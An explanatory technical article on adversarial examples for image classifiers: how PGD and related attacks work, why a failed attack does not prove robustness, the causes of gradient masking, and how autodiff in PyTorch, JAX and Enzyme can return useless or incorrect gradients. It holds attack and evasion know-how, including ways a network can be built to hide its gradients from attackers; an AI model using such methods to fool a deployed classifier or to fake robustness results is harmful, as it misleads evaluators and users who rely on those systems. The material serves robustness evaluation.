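# Reliability of Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks and of Checks for Gradient Masking

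## What a failed gradient attack can mean

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has changed, within a stated limit, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. In the most studied case, a neural network labels a photograph correctly, the attacker changes the pixel values by amounts a person would barely notice, and the network then assigns a different label. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2020) traces the name to research on deep networks from around 2014, though researchers had fooled spam filters with altered e-mails ten years earlier.

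Researchers test how well a network resists adversarial changes to its input by attacking it and counting how often the attacks fail. Most of these attacks follow the gradient, the set of derivatives that describes how a small change in each pixel would change the network's error. If an attack fails, the network may be robust, but the gradient may also have been useless for the search, or the software may have computed it incorrectly. In all three cases, the evaluator sees the network keep its accuracy.

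### The attack as a search for high loss

An evaluation must first limit how much the attacker can change the input. Otherwise, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) defines $x'$ as an adversarial example for the input $x$ when the network misclassifies $x'$ and $D(x, x') \leq \epsilon$, where $D$ measures distance and $\epsilon$ is the limit. For images, the distance is usually a norm. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any pixel value, the $\ell_2$ norm is Euclidean distance, and $\ell_0$ counts the pixels that differ. A common setting is $\ell_\infty$ with $\epsilon = 8/255$, which lets every pixel value change at once, each by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

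Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's task as a maximisation. The network's weights $\theta$ stay fixed, $S$ is the set of allowed changes, $y$ is the correct label, and $L$ is a loss, a number that grows as the network's output gets worse. The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that solves

$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

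The attacker wants to change the network's label, but a label either changes or doesn't, so it provides no gradient to follow. The attack instead increases a loss, which may change the label along the way. The usual loss is cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) climbs in a single step of size $\epsilon$. Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

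$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\left(x^t + \alpha \, \mathrm{sgn}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right).$$

Here $\nabla_x L$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\Pi_{x+S}$ is the projection, which moves any point outside the allowed region to the nearest point inside it. For an $\ell_\infty$ limit, the projection clips each pixel value to within $\epsilon$ of the original. Despite its name, the attack follows the gradient uphill to increase the loss. Evaluators often run it from several random starting points in the region.

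The sign function returns 1 for any positive number, −1 for any negative number and 0 for zero. A derivative of $10^{-16}$ therefore moves a pixel as far as a derivative of 1, and is just as useful unless rounding error has corrupted its sign. A derivative of exactly zero leaves the pixel unchanged. If all the derivatives are zero, the next gradient is also zero (unless the network is random), and PGD stays at the same point however many steps it runs.

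A bug that doubled every derivative would therefore make no difference to this attack, but one that flipped signs or turned small values into zeros could ruin the search. Taking the sign is specific to the $\ell_\infty$ version. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, give the general rule, which is to follow the steepest direction in whatever norm limits the perturbation.

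### Where the gradient comes from

Software computes these gradients by automatic differentiation (autodiff), which applies the chain rule to the operations that a program executes. Attacks rely on its reverse mode, which has two phases, as *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) explains. The program first runs forwards while the software records the intermediate values. The software then works backwards from the output, multiplying by the derivative of one operation at a time.

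The function $y = (3x)^2$ consists of two operations, $v = 3x$ and $y = v^2$. At $x = 1$, the forward run gives $v = 3$ and $y = 9$. The backward run starts from 1 and multiplies it by the derivative of the squaring, $2v = 6$, and then by the derivative of the tripling, 3, which gives 18. Differentiating $9x^2$ directly gives $18x$, which is also 18 at $x = 1$.

A network differs only in having far more operations. One backward run gives the derivative for every pixel value and typically takes two or three times as much work as running the network once. Estimating the same gradient from function values would take at least one extra run per pixel value, which is over 3,000 runs for a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels. However, the result of the backward run depends on the derivative rule for each operation, and a single factor of zero cancels any gradient passing through it. Libraries such as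 PyTorch attach the rules to large tensor operations, while Enzyme, a compiler tool, can work on low-level code that the compiler has already optimised.

### A success is proof, a failure is not

Anyone can verify an adversarial example by measuring the change, running the network and comparing the label, without knowing how the attacker found it. This check doesn't use the gradient, so an incorrect gradient cannot produce a false success. At worst it wastes the attacker's time. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018), which coined the term "obfuscated gradients", notes that an attacker needs only one method that works, while a defender has to show that none can.

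Researchers still need to check that an attack's changes to an image stay within the allowed limit. Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) had to correct *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* because the first version's attack ran in stages and measured each stage's change from the previous stage's output, not from the original image. The resulting changes were ten times larger than the limit. For the corrected version, they saved the altered images to disk and tested them with a separate script.

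A failed attack produces no adversarial example to verify. As *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) notes, it cannot guarantee that the allowed region contains none, and a stronger attack might still find one. An attack also tests only a tiny fraction of the region. A PGD run of 100 steps visits about a hundred images. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 pixel values, and if each can take 17 whole-number levels (up to 8 up, up to 8 down, or unchanged), the number of allowed images has close to 3,800 digits.

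Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under attack, is therefore an upper bound on the network's true robustness. It includes every input on which the attack failed, even if an adversarial example exists for that input, and adding another attack can lower the figure but not raise it.

Zhang and colleagues show how far a defence's measured accuracy can fall when the attack changes. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, the defence they tested kept 61.8% accuracy under AutoAttack, the standard set of four attacks that Croce and Hein assembled. Plain PGD with 500 steps reduced accuracy to 54.0%. Building the adversarial examples on a copy of the network with a simpler averaging step gave 32.6%, averaging the gradient over the defence's randomness gave 27.5%, and using more steps, more averaging and a different loss gave 11.3%.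 The network being tested was the same throughout. These figures rest on only 100 test images, but their standard deviations of two to three points are small compared with the total fall of about fifty points.

A failed attack can still be evidence that a network is robust. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, without outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do significantly better than PGD, though they conceded that isolated points of much higher loss might exist. The experiment is a fair reason to trust PGD on the kinds of network they tried, trained either normally or on adversarial examples. It is not a reason to trust PGD on a network whose gradients don't guide the search toward adversarial examples, because 100,000 searches could all fail there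 for the same reason. Carlini and colleagues also warn that attacks very often fail only because of a correctable mistake in applying them. How strongly a failed attack supports robustness therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking it would have found an adversarial example if one existed.

### Gradient masking and the four causes

This problem is usually called gradient masking. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) used the term for defences that construct a model without useful gradients, and later authors have used it more broadly or more narrowly. Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, includes gradients that are too small, are too noisy or point the wrong way, whether or not the defender intended this. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, use it to mean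 that the attack estimates the gradient incorrectly, which would exclude a gradient that is correct but useless. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, treats masking as a matter of degree.

Gradient masking, in the broader and more practical sense, is any condition in which the gradients an attack uses do not lead it to adversarial examples that exist. It can arise without a defence. Mahmood and colleagues found gradients of exactly zero at PGD's first step on ordinary networks they had trained to read ballot marks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with an attack that uses only function values, and reports masking in one type of kernel classifier.

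Because the term covers such different faults, it helps to ask why an attack failed. There are four possible causes, and the later sections use the same division.

1. No adversarial example exists within the limit. The network is robust at that input and every attack will fail.
2. The gradient is correct but uninformative. The software returned the true derivative, and the derivative does not help the search.
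3. The gradient is incorrect. The software returned something other than the derivative of the function that the network evaluates.
4. The search or its loss is badly chosen. A different step size, more steps or another loss would have found an adversarial example.

Gomes trained a network on FGSM examples with a limit of 16/255 and then attacked it with FGSM at the same limit. Its accuracy was 88.5%, higher than its 71.0% on unaltered images, but PGD at that limit reduced its accuracy to 0%. The gradient was uninformative for FGSM because the loss rose sharply along it close to each image and then fell again, so a single long step ended at a harmless point. For comparison, a network he trained on PGD examples with a limit of 8/255 scored 35.0% under FGSM, 29.5% under PGD and 27.5% under AutoAttack, all at 8/255. These scores are close, as one would expect if the robustness is modest but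 real.

One could equally blame the search in the FGSM case, since PGD succeeded on the same network with gradients of the same loss. The causes overlap at the edges, and masking depends on both the network and the attack. A poor loss can cause masking because each loss has its own gradient, but a search that stops too early does not count as masking. Croce and Hein name a fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as two reasons why PGD fails, and the cross-entropy loss can also produce incorrect gradients. When a network gives the correct label a probability of almost 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that the computer may store it as zero, which is called underflow. The true derivative is not zero, and its sign would have been enough for PGD, so underflow is classed here as an incorrect gradient even though changing the loss can fix it.

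Gradients can also be wrong without underflow. *Auto-ART* (2026), a synthesis of the literature, cites work showing that defences which clean the input with a diffusion model (a network that removes noise in many small steps) had passed wrong gradients back to the attack. It also finds no unified procedure for handling masking across deterministic, random, multimodal and agentic systems.

### A staircase whose slope is zero

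A function of one variable is enough to show how a correct gradient can be useless. Let

$$q(x) = \frac{\mathrm{round}(8x)}{8},$$

which rounds $x$ to the nearest eighth, and take $x = 0.3$. Then $8x = 2.4$, which rounds to 2, and $q(x) = 0.25$. The function stays at 0.25 until $x$ passes 0.3125, where it jumps to 0.375. Suppose that a classifier changes its label when $q(x)$ exceeds 0.3, and that the attacker may move $x$ by up to 0.05. The point 0.32 is then an adversarial example. PGD starting from 0.3 does not find it: the rounding has slope zero, the backward run multiplies by that zero, and the attack never takes a step. Autodiff has made no mistake, because the derivative at 0.3 really is 0.

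A central difference can test this result by estimating the slope from function values alone, as $(q(x+h) - q(x-h))/(2h)$. With $h = 0.01$, both points, 0.31 and 0.29, lie on the same stair, so the estimate is 0, which agrees with the derivative. With $h = 0.25$, the points are 0.55 and 0.05, the function values are 0.5 and 0, and the estimate is $0.5/0.5 = 1$, the slope of the straight line that the staircase follows. An attack that used this second estimate would move to the right and soon cross the edge.

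Goodfellow used a staircase like this one, with 255 stairs per unit, to argue against CLEVER, a method that estimates robustness from sampled gradients. Placed in front of a network, the staircase reduces the precision of the input to 8 bits and otherwise leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. But it makes the gradient zero almost everywhere, so CLEVER would have given such a network a high robustness score. Rounding has the same effect on the gradient in networks that store their numbers at low precision to save memory. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (2026) warns that this gives a false sense of security, since an attacker can build adversarial examples on a smooth full-precision copy of the network instead.

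*DRIFT* (2025), which proposes a defence for image classifiers, uses the small-step comparison. It compares autodiff slopes with central differences for steps from $10^{-2}$ to $10^{-4}$ and takes the small mismatch as a sign of "informative, non-masked gradients". The gradients in that evaluation were of ordinary size, with a median length of 1.67, so a completely flat staircase does not explain the small mismatch. But a slightly tilted staircase can also pass the check and send PGD the wrong way. If $q(x)$ is replaced with $q(x) - 0.1x$, the derivative at 0.3 is −0.1, and so is the central difference with $h = 0.01$. PGD now moves, but to the left, and stops at the edge of the allowed region, where the function is 0.225. At 0.32, to the right of the starting point, the function is 0.343 and the label has changed.

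## What the theorems guarantee about computed gradients

The staircases at the end of the last section had correct gradients that didn't help the attack. Autodiff can also return an incorrect gradient without having a bug, because it returns a number even at points where the network has no derivative. Mathematicians have proved that such points are rare, but how much this reassures an evaluator depends on what "rare" means in each theorem and whether the theorem is about the network's weights or its input.

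### Kinks and the values autodiff returns there

Most image classifiers use $\mathrm{relu}(x) = \max(x, 0)$ in their neurons. Its slope is 0 for negative $x$ and 1 for positive $x$, and it has a kink at $x = 0$, where its slope is undefined. Maximum pooling (MaxPool), which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a kink wherever two values tie for largest. An if-statement can produce a kink or a jump at the input where the program switches branches.

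TensorFlow and PyTorch return 0 as the derivative of relu at its kink, as Lee, Yu and colleagues (2020) note in *On Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Non-Differentiable Functions*. This is a convention, and any value from 0 to 1 would be defensible, since a line through the origin with such a slope never rises above the graph of relu.

The convention can produce a wrong answer when two kinks cancel. Lee, Park and Aiken (2023), in *On the Correctness of Automatic Differentiation for Neural Networks with Machine-Representable Parameters*, give an example that they credit to Kakade and Lee:

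$$f(x) = \mathrm{relu}(x) - \mathrm{relu}(-x).$$

For positive $x$ the first term is $x$ and the second is 0. For negative $x$ the first is 0 and the second is $-x$, which the minus sign turns back into $x$. So $f(x) = x$ everywhere, and its slope is 1 everywhere, including at 0. But autodiff applies the chain rule to each term, and at $x = 0$ it computes

$$\mathrm{relu}'(0) - \mathrm{relu}'(0) \cdot (-1) = 2\,\mathrm{relu}'(0) = 0.$$

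Setting $\mathrm{relu}'(0)$ to 1 would give 2, which is also wrong. Only one half would give the right slope. If the programmer had written $x$ instead, autodiff would have returned 1, so the computed gradient depends on the code as well as on the function. With $\mathrm{relu}'(0)$ set to 0, PGD would never move if it started at exactly 0, but it would get the correct slope if it started at 0.001.

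### Piecewise analytic functions

Lee, Yu and colleagues show gaps in the usual defence of autodiff, which is that kinks form a set of measure zero, so a real number drawn at random has probability zero of landing on one. Let $f(x) = 1/2$ for every $x$, and let $g(y) = \mathrm{relu}(y - 1/2) + 1/2$. The only kink in $g$ is at $y = 1/2$, and $f$ sends every input there, so at every $x$ the chain rule for $g(f(x))$ needs a derivative that doesn't exist. They also build two continuous functions that are each differentiable almost everywhere, but whose composition has no derivative on half of the interval from 0 to 1.

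They therefore work with a narrower class of functions. An analytic function, such as a polynomial or an exponential, equals its own Taylor series near every point. A function is "piecewise analytic under analytic partition" (PAP) if one can cut its inputs into a finite or countable number of pieces such that

- inequalities between analytic functions mark out each piece, and
- on each piece the function agrees with a single analytic formula.

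Relu has two pieces, $x > 0$ with the formula $x$ and $x \leq 0$ with the formula 0. Lee, Yu and colleagues know of no basic operation used in practice that falls outside the class.

One gets what they call an intensional derivative by differentiating the formula on each piece and using the result on the whole piece, boundary included. With the two pieces above, the intensional derivative of relu at 0 is 0, as in the libraries. But one could also make the point 0 its own piece, with the formula $cx$ for any constant $c$. This formula has the right value at 0, and its derivative there is $c$. A function can thus have many intensional derivatives, but each agrees with the true derivative except on a set of measure zero.

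Unlike ordinary derivatives, intensional derivatives obey the chain rule at every input, and the main theorem follows from this. If the software uses an intensional derivative for each basic operation and combines them by the chain rule, it computes an intensional derivative of the whole program, and this equals the true derivative at almost all inputs.

Lee, Yu and colleagues report that TensorFlow and PyTorch violate the condition on basic operations by returning infinity for the slope of the square root at 0, which is not an intensional derivative. The function $\sqrt{0 \cdot x}$ is 0 for every $x$, so its slope is also 0, but autodiff multiplies infinity by 0 and returns NaN ("not a number") for every $x$.

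The theorem also does not rule out uninformative gradients. The rounding staircase is a PAP function because it is constant on each stair, so its slope of 0 is correct under the theorem. Lee, Yu and colleagues distinguish the correctness of autodiff from the correctness of algorithms built on it. Suppose a program returns $x^2$ but handles $x = 1$ as a special case and returns the constant 1. The function is unchanged and its slope at 1 is 2, yet autodiff can return 0 there and still satisfy the theorem. Gradient descent that starts at 1 then stays there.

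### Conservative fields

Bolte and Pauwels (2019), in *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, reached a similar result by a different route. They start from the fact that integrating a derivative recovers the change in the function. Let $D$ assign to each point a set of vectors, all of which count as acceptable gradients there. $D$ is a conservative field for $f$ if, along every path $x(t)$ (with mild conditions on the path),

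$$\frac{d}{dt} f(x(t)) = \langle v, \dot{x}(t) \rangle \quad \text{for every } v \in D(x(t)),$$

at almost all times $t$. In words, the rate at which $f$ changes along the path is the inner product of the velocity with any of the acceptable gradients.

The function $x$, written with two relus, shows why this definition allows the wrong value. Suppose that $D(0)$ contains both 0 and 1. The spurious 0 never affects the integral. A path that crosses the origin is there only for an instant, and the definition only has to hold at almost all times. A path that rests at the origin has velocity 0, so the product is 0 whichever value one picks.

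Bolte and Pauwels prove that a conservative field equals the ordinary gradient almost everywhere, and that autodiff's output belongs to such a field for a broad class of functions. *Piecewise smooth functions and conservative fields* (2026) gives a simpler construction for piecewise smooth functions. The theory applies only to locally Lipschitz functions, whose steepness is bounded near each point. It therefore doesn't cover a staircase function with jumps, even though that function is PAP.

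*A mathematical model for automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2020), also by Bolte and Pauwels, examines how the spurious values affect an optimiser. It compares the field with the Clarke subdifferential, which contains the limits of true derivatives at nearby points and everything between those limits. For the function $x$, the Clarke subdifferential contains only 1. A point is an artificial critical point if the field contains 0 there but the Clarke subdifferential does not. The origin is one in this example. Such points could trap an optimiser, but the paper proves that stochastic gradient descent generically avoids ending at one. This is reassuring for training, but the guarantee doesn't carry over to PGD, which takes sign steps and may start from an unaltered image.

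### Machine numbers and bias terms

A computer can represent only finitely many numbers, and a finite set has measure zero. The theorems so far would therefore hold even if autodiff were wrong at every number a computer can store. Lee, Park and Aiken construct a program for which this happens. In a simpler variant of it, $M$ is the set of 256 levels that an 8-bit pixel can take, and

$$p(x) = x - \sum_{c \in M} \left[(x - c) - \mathrm{relu}(x - c) + \mathrm{relu}(c - x)\right].$$

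Each bracket equals 0, so $p$ returns the pixel $x$ unchanged. When $x$ equals one of the levels $c$, autodiff computes a slope of 1 for that bracket and 0 for all the others, so the total slope is $1 - 1 = 0$. Putting $p$ in front of a classifier would therefore make the computed gradient zero at every 8-bit image. A random start would avoid this by moving the pixels to values between the levels, where the computed slope is correctly 1, but it would not help if $M$ contained every floating-point number.

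Nobody would write such a program by accident, so Lee, Park and Aiken ask how often autodiff can go wrong in ordinary networks whose weights are machine numbers. They consider networks in which analytic layers, such as fully connected ones, alternate with activation functions that act on one neuron at a time. They define the *incorrect set* as the weights at which the network has a derivative but autodiff returns something else, and the *non-differentiable set* as the weights at which the network has no derivative.

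The answer depends on the biases, the constants that a layer adds to its outputs. If every neuron has its own bias, the incorrect set is empty, even for real-valued weights. The non-differentiable set may not be, but its share of all possible weight settings is at most

$$\frac{\text{total number of kinks in the activation functions}}{|M|},$$

where $|M|$ is now the number of values that each weight can take. A relu neuron contributes one kink. For a network with a million of them and 32-bit weights, the bound is about $10^6 / 2^{32}$, or 0.02%. With 16-bit weights it exceeds 1 and says nothing. Lee, Park and Aiken also construct networks that reach at least half the bound, so one cannot improve it much in general.

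The count works because a bias shifts its neuron's input directly, so once all the other weights are fixed, at most one value of the bias puts the neuron exactly on a given kink. Shifting the bias also explains why the incorrect set is empty. If a neuron sits on its kink and the network's output depends on that neuron, the output changes at different rates when the bias moves slightly up or down, so the network has no derivative there. So if the network does have a derivative, the output cannot depend on the neuron to first order, and autodiff multiplies its arbitrary value for $\mathrm{relu}'(0)$ by zero.

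On the non-differentiable set, autodiff returns a member of the Clarke subdifferential if the derivative assigned at each kink is the limit of the slopes on one side of it (0 or 1 for relu). Without biases, the incorrect set can be non-empty, but for fully connected and convolutional layers with relu, a bound of the same form applies to the union of the two sets.

### From weights to inputs

These results concern derivatives with respect to the weights and biases, with the input held fixed. An attack holds the weights fixed and changes the input, and the guarantee does not survive the exchange. Take a small network with a bias for every neuron,

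$$z = \mathrm{relu}(x + b_1) - \mathrm{relu}(-x + b_2) + b_3,$$

and set all three biases to 0. As a function of the input, this is the earlier example. Its slope at $x = 0$ is 1, and autodiff returns 0. The theorem is still true, because as a function of the biases the network has a kink at this setting: raising $b_1$ raises the output, while lowering $b_1$ does nothing. During an attack the biases cannot move, so the two kinks cancel.

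Part of the result carries over to input gradients. The theorem applies if the attacker's change $\delta$ is treated as the bias of an extra first layer that adds $\delta$ to the image. The input gradient is then correct wherever the network is differentiable in its weights and input together. Lee, Park and Aiken provide a test for this. Differentiability fails exactly when the input to some neuron's activation function is at a kink and the backward pass delivers a nonzero derivative to that neuron. An evaluator could run the test at each step of an attack, and passing it would mean the gradient is correct, apart from rounding error.

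The numerical bound is less useful here because it is an average over all possible weights. An evaluator tests one trained network in a small region around each image, and the bound could hold even if that network's computed gradients were unreliable at many of the test images.

The theorems also don't cover many image classifiers. Lee, Park and Aiken exclude MaxPool and the residual connections that carry a value past a relu, and their results for networks without biases don't cover batch normalisation, a layer that rescales its inputs. A convolution usually has biases, but many outputs share each one, so it doesn't meet their definition of a layer with biases. Lee, Park and Aiken also assume that autodiff makes no rounding errors.

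### The choice of relu'(0) in finite precision

In exact arithmetic, the value of $\mathrm{relu}'(0)$ has no effect on training, with probability 1. *Numerical influence of ReLU'(0) on backpropagation* (Bertoin et al., 2021) tested this by training two copies of a network on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Both started with the same weights and saw the same images in the same order, but one used $\mathrm{relu}'(0) = 0$ and the other used 1. Their weights were identical until the 65th step, when the total difference jumped to more than 1. At that step, a neuron in the first hidden layer had received an input of exactly 0. A repeat of the run with $\mathrm{relu}'(0) = 0$ gave identical weights throughout, which rules out other sources of randomness.

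The cause was rounding. At each step, the smallest input to any neuron in that layer was typically between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-8}$, close to the precision of 32-bit arithmetic, so an exact 0 was bound to occur eventually. In 64-bit arithmetic the two copies did not diverge. Bertoin and colleagues then drew 1,000 random sets of weights for a network with three hidden layers and compared the gradients under the two conventions across MNIST.

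| Precision | Sets of weights with at least one difference | Share of weight and mini-batch pairs affected | Median size of the difference, relative to the gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 100% | 0.05% | 117 times |
| 32-bit | 40% | 0.0002% | 25 times |
| 64-bit | 0% | 0% | none |

The differences were rare but large. The stated margin of error for the middle column is 0.3 percentage points, which is larger than either figure, so we can conclude only that few pairs were affected. The differences could still harm training. A VGG11 network trained on CIFAR-10 lost accuracy when $\mathrm{relu}'(0)$ was more than about 0.1 from zero. Batch normalisation removed this effect, and the usual value of 0 performed best.

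All these gradients were with respect to weights. For an attack, the middle column is more relevant, since PGD uses the gradient for one image at a time and a single bad step among hundreds rarely matters. Some exact zeros do not come from rounding. A convolution without biases turns a patch of black pixels into exact zeros at any precision, and the convention $\mathrm{relu}'(0) = 0$ then blocks the gradient through the relus that follow. A random start usually removes these zeros too.

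*On the numerical reliability of nonsmooth autodiff* (Boustany, 2024) extended the experiments to MaxPool. When four values tie, the standard rule assigns the whole derivative to the first, $(1, 0, 0, 0)$, and an alternative splits it equally, $(0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25)$. Boustany subtracted one version from the other to get a program that always outputs 0. At one tie, its computed slope was −1.5. For a block of four identical values, where exact arithmetic gives a slope of 0, 32-bit arithmetic gave about $6 \times 10^{-8}$ at every setting he listed. In networks with MaxPool, the choice of rule changed the gradient by more than rounding error for all the 16-bit weights he sampled and some of the 32-bit ones. At 64 bits, the differences were only rounding errors.

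The choice of rule could matter more to a sign-based attack than you would expect from the sizes of the derivatives. Suppose the attack has to lower the maximum of four equal pixels. With the shared derivative, it lowers all four, since a slope of 0.25 counts as much as a slope of 1. With the standard rule, it lowers only the first pixel, so the maximum doesn't change. PGD would lower the other three in later steps, but FGSM has only one step.

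Rounding can also corrupt a gradient where the function has no kink. Johnson, Maxfield and colleagues (2023), in *Software-based Automatic Differentiation is Flawed*, computed $(x^2 - 4)/(x - 2)$, which simplifies to $x + 2$ and has slope 1. Very close to $x = 2$, PyTorch and TensorFlow returned a slope of 2 or NaN. Adding a small number $\epsilon$ to the size of the denominator, a common remedy, changed these results to slopes of around $4/\epsilon$ above 2 and $-4/\epsilon$ below it. The size of the error would not affect PGD, but below 2 PGD would step in the wrong direction because the sign is also wrong.

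*Floating-Point Networks with Automatic Differentiation Can Represent Almost All Floating-Point Functions* (Park, Park and Hwang, 2026) proves a more general result for input gradients. For almost any choice of outputs and almost any choice of gradients, there is a floating-point network that produces those outputs and for which autodiff returns those gradients with respect to the input. The gradients need not be related to the outputs, so a network can perform its task correctly while autodiff returns zero at every input. The proof covers ReLU and other common activation functions, and formats from 8 to 64 bits, so higher precision does not rule out such networks.

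Part of the construction works because the order of multiplication can change the result in floating point. In 32-bit arithmetic, $(10^{-30} \times 10^{-30}) \times 10^{30}$ gives 0 because the first product underflows, while $10^{-30} \times (10^{-30} \times 10^{30})$ gives $10^{-30}$. Park and colleagues also show that a single network can produce the chosen gradients under almost any loss, so changing the loss may not help, although it can fix ordinary underflow.

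This proves that such networks exist but gives no reason to expect training to produce one. Park and colleagues point out, however, that someone could build one deliberately to protect against gradient-based attacks. An attack that used only the network's outputs would be unaffected.

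## How frameworks and compilers compute a gradient

A computed gradient depends on how a function is coded as well as on the function itself. A network's code starts as a Python program that calls tensor operations, and a compiler may then merge, reorder or delete parts of it. Frameworks such as PyTorch and JAX differentiate the tensor operations. Enzyme differentiates the low-level code after optimisation, when much of the information that frameworks rely on is missing.

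### Recording operations in PyTorch

By default, PyTorch runs in eager mode, executing each tensor operation as soon as Python reaches it. PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics* explains that the library also adds each operation to a graph leading from the inputs to the outputs. Each node holds the derivative rule for its operation and any values from the forward run used to apply that rule. For example, PyTorch saves the input $x$ when squaring, because the derivative is $2x$, and saves the output when computing an exponential, because $e^x$ is its own derivative.

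For $\mathrm{relu}(x^3)$ at $x = 2$, the forward run computes $2^3 = 8$ and $\mathrm{relu}(8) = 8$, and records a node for each operation. The backward pass starts from 1 at the output. The relu node multiplies this by 1 because its input was positive, and the cube node multiplies it by $3x^2$ with the saved $x = 2$, which gives 12. At $x = -2$, the relu's input is −8, so its slope is 0 and the gradient is 0.

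PyTorch builds a new graph on every forward pass, so a PGD attack of 100 steps builds 100 graphs. Each graph contains only the operations that ran ("what you run is what you differentiate", in the documentation's words), so Python's own if-statements and loops need no derivative rules.

The documentation also lists what PyTorch does where an operation has no derivative. If the function is convex near the point, PyTorch uses the subgradient with the smallest norm, which is 0 for relu at 0. Another rule extends the gradient by continuity, which makes the gradient of the square root infinite at 0. Where the function is undefined, as with the square root of −1, the gradient is arbitrary and usually NaN.

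PyTorch adds an operation to the graph only if at least one of its inputs has the `requires_grad` flag set. A programmer can also turn off recording for a whole block of code with no-grad mode, which is ordinarily used for tasks such as updating weights during training. The backward pass treats values computed in that block as constants. If a defence returns $x + g(x)$ and computes $g(x)$ in no-grad mode, the backward pass gives a slope of 1 whatever $g$ does. This gradient is incorrect, but PyTorch shows no error message.

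An evaluator can also spoil a correct gradient after PyTorch has computed it. PyTorch adds each new gradient to the one already stored with the input. If the evaluator doesn't clear the stored gradient between PGD steps, each step follows the sign of the sum of all the gradients so far. PyTorch does detect a related mistake. It counts the changes to every tensor and raises an error if the program has overwritten a saved value before the backward pass reads it.

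### Tracing in JAX and torch.compile

Eager mode runs each operation without access to the whole program, so it cannot optimise across operations. JAX and PyTorch's torch.compile capture a larger piece of the program before compiling it.

JAX's *Ahead-of-time lowering and compilation* lists the stages of compiling a Python function. JAX traces the function for inputs of a given shape and number type, and writes the resulting operations in its own intermediate language, the jaxpr. It then translates the jaxpr into StableHLO, the input language of the XLA compiler, which produces optimised code for the processor.

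JAX derives a function's gradient itself, then passes it to XLA as a program to optimise. A programmer can apply `jax.grad`, JAX's gradient function, to a Python function or to one marked for compilation, because JAX can trace either. But if XLA has already compiled the function ahead of time, JAX raises an error.

JAX derives that program in two steps, which *Decomposing reverse-mode automatic differentiation* (2021) calls linearisation and transposition. The earlier example $y = (3x)^2$ has the operations $v = 3x$ and $y = v^2$. At $x = 1$, linearisation replaces them with the rules for small changes,

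$$dv = 3\,dx, \qquad dy = 6\,dv,$$

which turn a change in the input into a change in the output. Transposition reverses the direction, which gives the same backward run as before, multiplying by 6 and then by 3. Every basic operation needs a linearisation rule, but only the linear operations need a transposition rule, since nothing else is left after the first step. JAX's developers therefore don't have to write a separate backward rule for, say, the exponential.

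torch.compile follows a similar order. PyTorch's *torch.compiler* (2023) describes a component, AOT Autograd, that captures the backward pass ahead of time, and another, TorchInductor, that turns both passes into fast code. In *How does torch.compile work with autograd?*, a thread that the user youkaichao started on PyTorch's developer forum, a developer follows the function $\sin(\sin(x))$ through the process:

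1. AOT Autograd runs the function on placeholder tensors, sends them through PyTorch's ordinary autodiff, and records everything in one joint graph. The graph contains the output $\sin(\sin(x))$ and the gradient $\cos(\sin(x)) \cdot \cos(x)$.
2. It splits the joint graph into a forward and a backward graph, and chooses which values the forward graph will save. In this example it saves only $x$, and the backward graph computes $\sin(x)$ a second time.
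3. TorchInductor compiles each graph separately.

The optimiser can thus rearrange the gradient's arithmetic, but the gradient still comes from applying eager mode's derivative rules to the operations the programmer wrote. youkaichao had thought the compiler might find the short formula $z(1 - z)$ for the derivative of a sigmoid written as $z = 1/(1 + e^{-x})$. A developer replied that AOT Autograd has the information to do this, but that recomputing the sigmoid in the backward pass would probably be just as fast.

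If the Python code contains something that torch.compile cannot trace, such as a print statement in the middle of the function, the forward graph splits in two. The backward graph then splits at the same place (Fan, 2024, *Compiled Autograd*). Each piece still has its own backward graph, and PyTorch runs these graphs in turn.

Compiling early also fixes choices that eager mode leaves open until the backward pass runs. One example is autocast, a setting that runs some operations at lower precision. torch.compile compiles the backward pass for autocast either on or off, and PyTorch's *torch.compile has different autograd semantics* warns that the result can be silently incorrect if the setting is different when the backward pass runs.

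### How Enzyme builds a gradient

*Instead of Rewriting Foreign Code for Machine Learning, Automatically Synthesize Fast Gradients* (Moses and Churavy, 2020) introduced Enzyme so that people could differentiate physics simulators and other existing programs without rewriting them in a framework. Enzyme is a plug-in for LLVM, the compiler infrastructure behind languages such as C, C++, Rust, Swift and Julia. These languages all compile to LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), a low-level code made up of additions, multiplications, memory reads and writes, and jumps. Enzyme therefore needs derivative rules for these instructions and for standard mathematical functions, rather than for every tensor operation.

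Low-level code is difficult to differentiate because it doesn't always specify the types of its data. A program may copy 8 bytes of memory without indicating whether they hold one 64-bit number or two 32-bit numbers. To reverse the copy, the backward pass adds the derivatives stored for the destination to those stored for the source. This requires one 64-bit addition in the first case and two 32-bit additions in the second, and the wrong choice produces an incorrect gradient.

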